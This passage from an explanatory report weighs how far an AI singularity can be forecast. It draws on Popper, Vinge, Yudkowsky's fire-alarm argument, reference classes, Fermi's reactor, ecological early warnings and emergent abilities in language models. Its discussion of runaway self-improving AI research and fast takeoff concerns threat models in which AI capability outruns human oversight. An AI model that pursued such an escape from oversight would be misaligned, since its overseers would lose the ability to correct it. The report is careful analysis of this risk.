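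Popper also distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought astronomers could prophesy eclipses only because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself. He warned against mistaking trends for laws, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Von Foerster's population formula failed in this way. Trends can still be useful for prediction, though. Extrapolating the cost of solar power worked better than detailed models, and a forecaster can widen the error range to allow for a change in conditions.

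Popper's argument therefore counts against anyone who derives the date of the singularity from a law of history, as Kurzweil does, but it has much less force against someone who gives a 40% chance by 2040. McDonough, a commentator on Popper, similarly concludes that the argument refutes certain "scientific" forms of historicism. Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. The models of self-accelerating research have this form, since they imply that progress will keep speeding up if AI does the research and λ/β stays above 1. Popper's objection applies only when a forecaster claims to know that the conditions will hold.

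### Vinge on minds beyond ours

Vinge argued that human models of the future fail once machines surpass people. He seems to assume that predicting what a mind will do requires following its reasoning, and that nobody can follow the reasoning of a far greater mind. If both assumptions hold, people cannot predict events that such minds determine.

The first premise is too strong. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves but can confidently predict that the champion will win, because the weak player knows what the champion is trying to achieve. People could make similar predictions about a superhuman machine only if they knew its goals, and even then they would foresee the result but not how the machine would achieve it.

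Vinge also distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which think like a person but much faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which think in a qualitatively better way. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce any human insight. People have some idea of what human researchers achieve with more time, so weakly superhuman minds are less mysterious, and his argument is more convincing for strongly superhuman ones.

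Vinge's argument does not rule out forecasting the date. He gave a range of dates himself and listed symptoms to watch for, such as automation reaching higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace sooner. He thought a new idea took decades to spread when he began writing, but by 1993 it seemed to take 18 months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he aged.

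He expected the moment itself to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Someone could still forecast the decade well, just as a seismologist can be right about the risk of an earthquake over thirty years without knowing when it will strike.

### Yudkowsky on the missing fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is more about agreement among people than about prediction. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of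 the time.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. His argument about AGI is roughly this:

1. Most people will act on a danger only after a signal that everyone accepts.
2. People will be able to dispute every sign of AGI until AGI exists.
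3. Therefore people who wait for an accepted signal will act too late.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. People further from the work were even more surprised. Yudkowsky argues that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by their own knowledge and by how hard the work feels with present tools. Those tools improve quickly. In 2017 he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

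These are selected examples. People also said flight was decades away when it was, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and Fermi's 10% chance may have been reasonable on the evidence of 1939. One reader replied to the essay with the example of someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, that person expects to need twenty more. The forecast is correct each time, yet the 1 always comes sooner than the most recent forecast. If breakthroughs arrive this way, a surprise doesn't show that the forecast was mistaken, and nobody can do better. If they follow a gradual build-up, as the rise in METR's time horizons suggests for some abilities, a forecaster who predicts the same wait every year is making a mistake.

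Yudkowsky also questioned a conference panel that had mostly agreed AGI was far off. He asked its members to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking any. The other said programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. A few months later the best score jumped to about 70%. The second prediction proved correct, but not by much, because programs reached about 90% during 2019. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about distant dates was not based on a worked-out model of progress.

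He expected experts to keep disagreeing, and that has held up well. He imagined that sceptics near the end would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer-science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and experts still disagree about whether AGI is here, imminent or decades away. He was less accurate in assuming that an AI that seems smart in conversation would already be an AGI, so that this sign could give no warning. Chatbots began to seem smart in conversation years ago, and most researchers do not think those early chatbots were AGI.

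The first premise is also open to doubt, because an organisation can decide in advance what it will treat as an alarm. Another reader of the essay observed that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is an alarm of this kind, and the company announced that it had reached the threshold when there was no general agreement that AGI was close. But a company still has to interpret its own threshold, and METR thought Anthropic might have crossed this one earlier than the company said.

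### The belief in inevitable exponentials

Another objection is that confident forecasts of a singularity express a belief about history more than a finding about technology. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that calling the transformation inevitable requires three assumptions: non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, patterns from the distant past still hold, and technology will keep growing exponentially. They think none of these can be proved scientifically, and conclude that certainty about the outcome is closer to faith than to science.

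Fisher and Severini's best example long predates computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and generalized this into a "law of acceleration". He later extended it to human thought, which he expected to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They find similar reasoning in Altman's phrase "Moore's Law for everything" and in books by Kurzweil and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft.

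They suspect the same belief influenced forecasts that look more scientific. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on expert surveys, but only 31% of the people he and Müller contacted replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the two had organised. AI Impacts' first survey, which drew on a wider group of researchers, put human-level AI about ten to twenty years later. That gap is consistent with bias in the earlier sample, although the two surveys also defined the event differently.

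The sceptics' curves also rest on assumptions. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he presented the figure as rough. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

The objection counts against calling a singularity inevitable but not against giving it a probability, and Fisher and Severini accept that the weaker position is defensible. They go too far in treating the dispute as mostly non-technical. Whether growth continues depends on whether innovations outpace the bottlenecks that new complexity creates. This is close to asking whether λ/β is above 1, which data can help answer. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 finding that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, and METR has since measured an acceleration at Anthropic. Systems trained on human behaviour already do better than people in parts of mathematics,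 contrary to a sceptical argument Fisher and Severini report from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who held that such systems would not do better than people.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore said that his law became more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, quotes him and argues that AGI forecasts have similar effects, since predictions that AGI will arrive soon attract money and talent. If a forecast comes true partly because people believed it, its accuracy is weak evidence that the original reasoning was sound.

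### Which past cases count

A forecaster who distrusts grand theories can look at how similar events, which statisticians call a reference class, turned out in the past. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this approach at length online in 2008. Hanson treated the arrival of advanced AI as the next in a series of changes in growth, after farming and industry. He argued that people should trust an idea in a strange case only if it has already worked in many familiar ones.

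Yudkowsky instead based his argument on the causes of intelligence. During the earlier changes, people with much the same brains built better tools and institutions. An AI that improves its own design changes the intelligence doing the design work, and he thought no past case was similar enough to predict how fast that process would go. In the 2017 essay he added that if people had records of a thousand Earths, they might find that mastery of the board game Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, but they have seen only one Earth.

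The choice of class can determine the answer:

| Past cases | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|
| Changes in the growth of the world economy | Another large acceleration is possible, at a very uncertain date |
| Dated predictions of human-level AI up to 2005 | Forecast dates are too early |
| Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 | Forecasts of progress are mostly too slow |
| Costs of 53 improving technologies | Progress continues near its trend, with large random shocks |

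AI Impacts made the most direct attempt to estimate a base rate for sudden change. In a 2020 report, it searched 37 technological trends for single steps that equalled many years of earlier progress. It found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than its predecessors. On average, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump each year.

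That rate is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers looked for trends in which they expected to find jumps. At that rate, a single trend has about a 2% chance of a large jump in twenty years, and someone who follows thirty independent trends over the same period has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one.

Reference classes protect against persuasive but wrong arguments, such as Moravec's argument from computing power. Causal reasoning is necessary when the process is new. The first nuclear weapons were among the largest jumps AI Impacts identified. Extrapolating from trends in chemical explosives would not have predicted them, but physicists working on the project knew roughly what to expect.

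### The Chicago reactor

Those physicists had already predicted one threshold very closely. Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Whether this chain reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows.

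The team could measure its approach to 1. When k is below 1, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, counting itself. This is the same sum as in Yudkowsky's condition for an intelligence explosion.

| k | Neutrons per starting neutron | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

The neutron count rises ever more steeply as k nears 1, but its inverse falls steadily to zero. As the pile grew, the physicists measured the count and extrapolated its inverse, adjusted for the pile's shape, to zero. They expected the reaction to become self-sustaining at around the 56th layer. They stopped building after the 57th, and on 2 December 1942 they pulled out the last control rod and the reaction sustained itself. With k at about 1.0006, its intensity doubled roughly every two minutes, slowly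 enough for people to shut it down.

This kind of precision was impossible in 1939, when Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely. Physicists still had to measure how many neutrons each fission released and how many the graphite absorbed. In 1941 an early test pile implied that even an infinitely large one would have a reproduction factor of only 0.87. Purer materials had raised that figure above 1 by the summer of 1942, so the team then only had to build a large enough pile.

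The case supports Yudkowsky as well as his critics, because it shows that a few dozen people can predict a threshold that everyone else misses. The team saw the threshold coming, but it worked in secret, and most of the world learned about nuclear energy from the news of Hiroshima.

### Warning signs in lakes

Ecologists have looked for thresholds in systems where they cannot calculate the critical point. A clear lake may absorb more and more pollution with little visible change and then turn murky within a season. Before such a change, theory predicts that the lake will recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect that researchers call critical slowing down. If y is the distance from the normal state and r the rate of recovery, then

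dy/dt = −r·y + random shocks

As r approaches zero, the system recovers more slowly, so the effects of successive shocks accumulate. The variance of y is proportional to 1/r, and the correlation between y on one day and the next is e^(−r) if r is a daily rate. If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An ecologist can therefore detect the loss of stability from ordinary readings without knowing where the threshold is.

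Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested for early warning signs of an ecosystem shift in a whole lake in the northern United States and published the results in 2011. They gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, until the food web reorganised, and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. The signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

False alarms are a serious problem. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that switched state purely by chance, without losing stability first. When they selected only the histories that ended in a switch, as a researcher who studies past collapses does, the usual indicators often rose beforehand. False alarms also make up a larger share of warnings when the event is rare. Suppose a test detects 80% of lakes that are about to change and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If two lakes in a hundred are about to change,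 only about one alarm in seven is real.

The method would be hard to apply to AI. It needs a long series of frequent readings from a system that tends to return to a stable state. Ecologists can take readings from a lake every few minutes, but an AI company releases a few leading models a year. The method also gives no warning when a large shock pushes a system past its threshold.

### Sudden abilities in language models

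AI researchers have debated a smaller version of this question. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities of language models, which appeared in larger models but not in small ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small ones. In some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the scoring method could create sudden jumps in a model's measured ability. If a model must get every digit of a ten-digit answer right, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others, then raising that chance from 50% to 90% raises its chance of getting the whole answer right from about 0.1% to 35%.

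| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays almost at zero until the model gets about 70% of digits right, then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit or looked at the probabilities that models assigned to the correct answer, many jumps turned into smooth curves. As RAND points out in its review, this weakens claims of sudden leaps but also fits with steady, predictable progress with scale.

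Later work found that the metric is only part of the explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even with smooth metrics. Some abilities therefore seem to have thresholds, but once a threshold is known from earlier models, a forecaster can track loss to see a new model approaching it.

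Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict the threshold before models reached it. They gave small models extra training on a particular task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. In some cases this let them predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fourfold range would give a little under a year's warning. The method works only for an ability that someone has already thought to test.

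### What forecasters can measure in AI

Fermi's team knew which quantity mattered and the value at which the reaction would become self-sustaining. They could measure that quantity as they built the pile and pause between layers. The table compares their position with that of the other forecasters.

| Threshold | Quantity to watch | Critical value | Measurement on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago reactor | k | 1 | Precise, as the pile grew |
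| Change in a lake | Recovery rate | 0 | Indirect, with false alarms |
| New ability in a language model | Training loss | Known only from earlier models | Good |
| Runaway AI research | λ/β | 1 | Poor, with estimates from 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Human-level AI | Disputed | Unknown | Only through tests of particular tasks |

Runaway research looks more like the reactor than critics of the comparison allow, because theory specifies both what to measure and its critical value. But the physicists knew k to within a fraction of a percent, while estimates of λ/β differ by a factor of nine. The ratio may also change as researchers use up the easy ideas. A company can train several new models in the time an evaluator needs to estimate λ/β.

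Forecasters of human-level AI don't even agree on which quantity to track. Computing power was the obvious candidate when Vinge wrote. He reports that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the gap between those estimates is about 46 years of progress.

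According to RAND's review, tests of particular tasks are a poor substitute because they stop being informative once most models do well. On MMLU, many models since GPT-4 have scored in the high 80s. Test questions can also leak into the training data. In one experiment, researchers hid an answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time. According to the review, small teams build the influential forecasting models, and outsiders seldom try to reproduce them. No forecaster has a record on AGI itself, since it would be a single event that has not clearly happened.

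RAND's researchers trust measures of what goes into AI, such as computing power and investment, more than any particular date. Those measures show how much effort companies are putting into AI, but not how close a threshold is.

Outsiders might get a clearer warning if the change is gradual. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, about five times the recent rate, which would be hard to miss. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that the acceleration could happen inside AI companies before it affects the economy. In that case, the staff and any evaluators they admit would be in the position of Fermi's team, and everyone else would have to rely on them for warning.

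RAND's researchers therefore recommend that governments decide in advance what would trigger a change of plan. Once AI can complete several-week software projects unaided, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research, they suggest rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress. METR's latest time horizons and Anthropic's figures on the work that Claude leads still fall short of these triggers.
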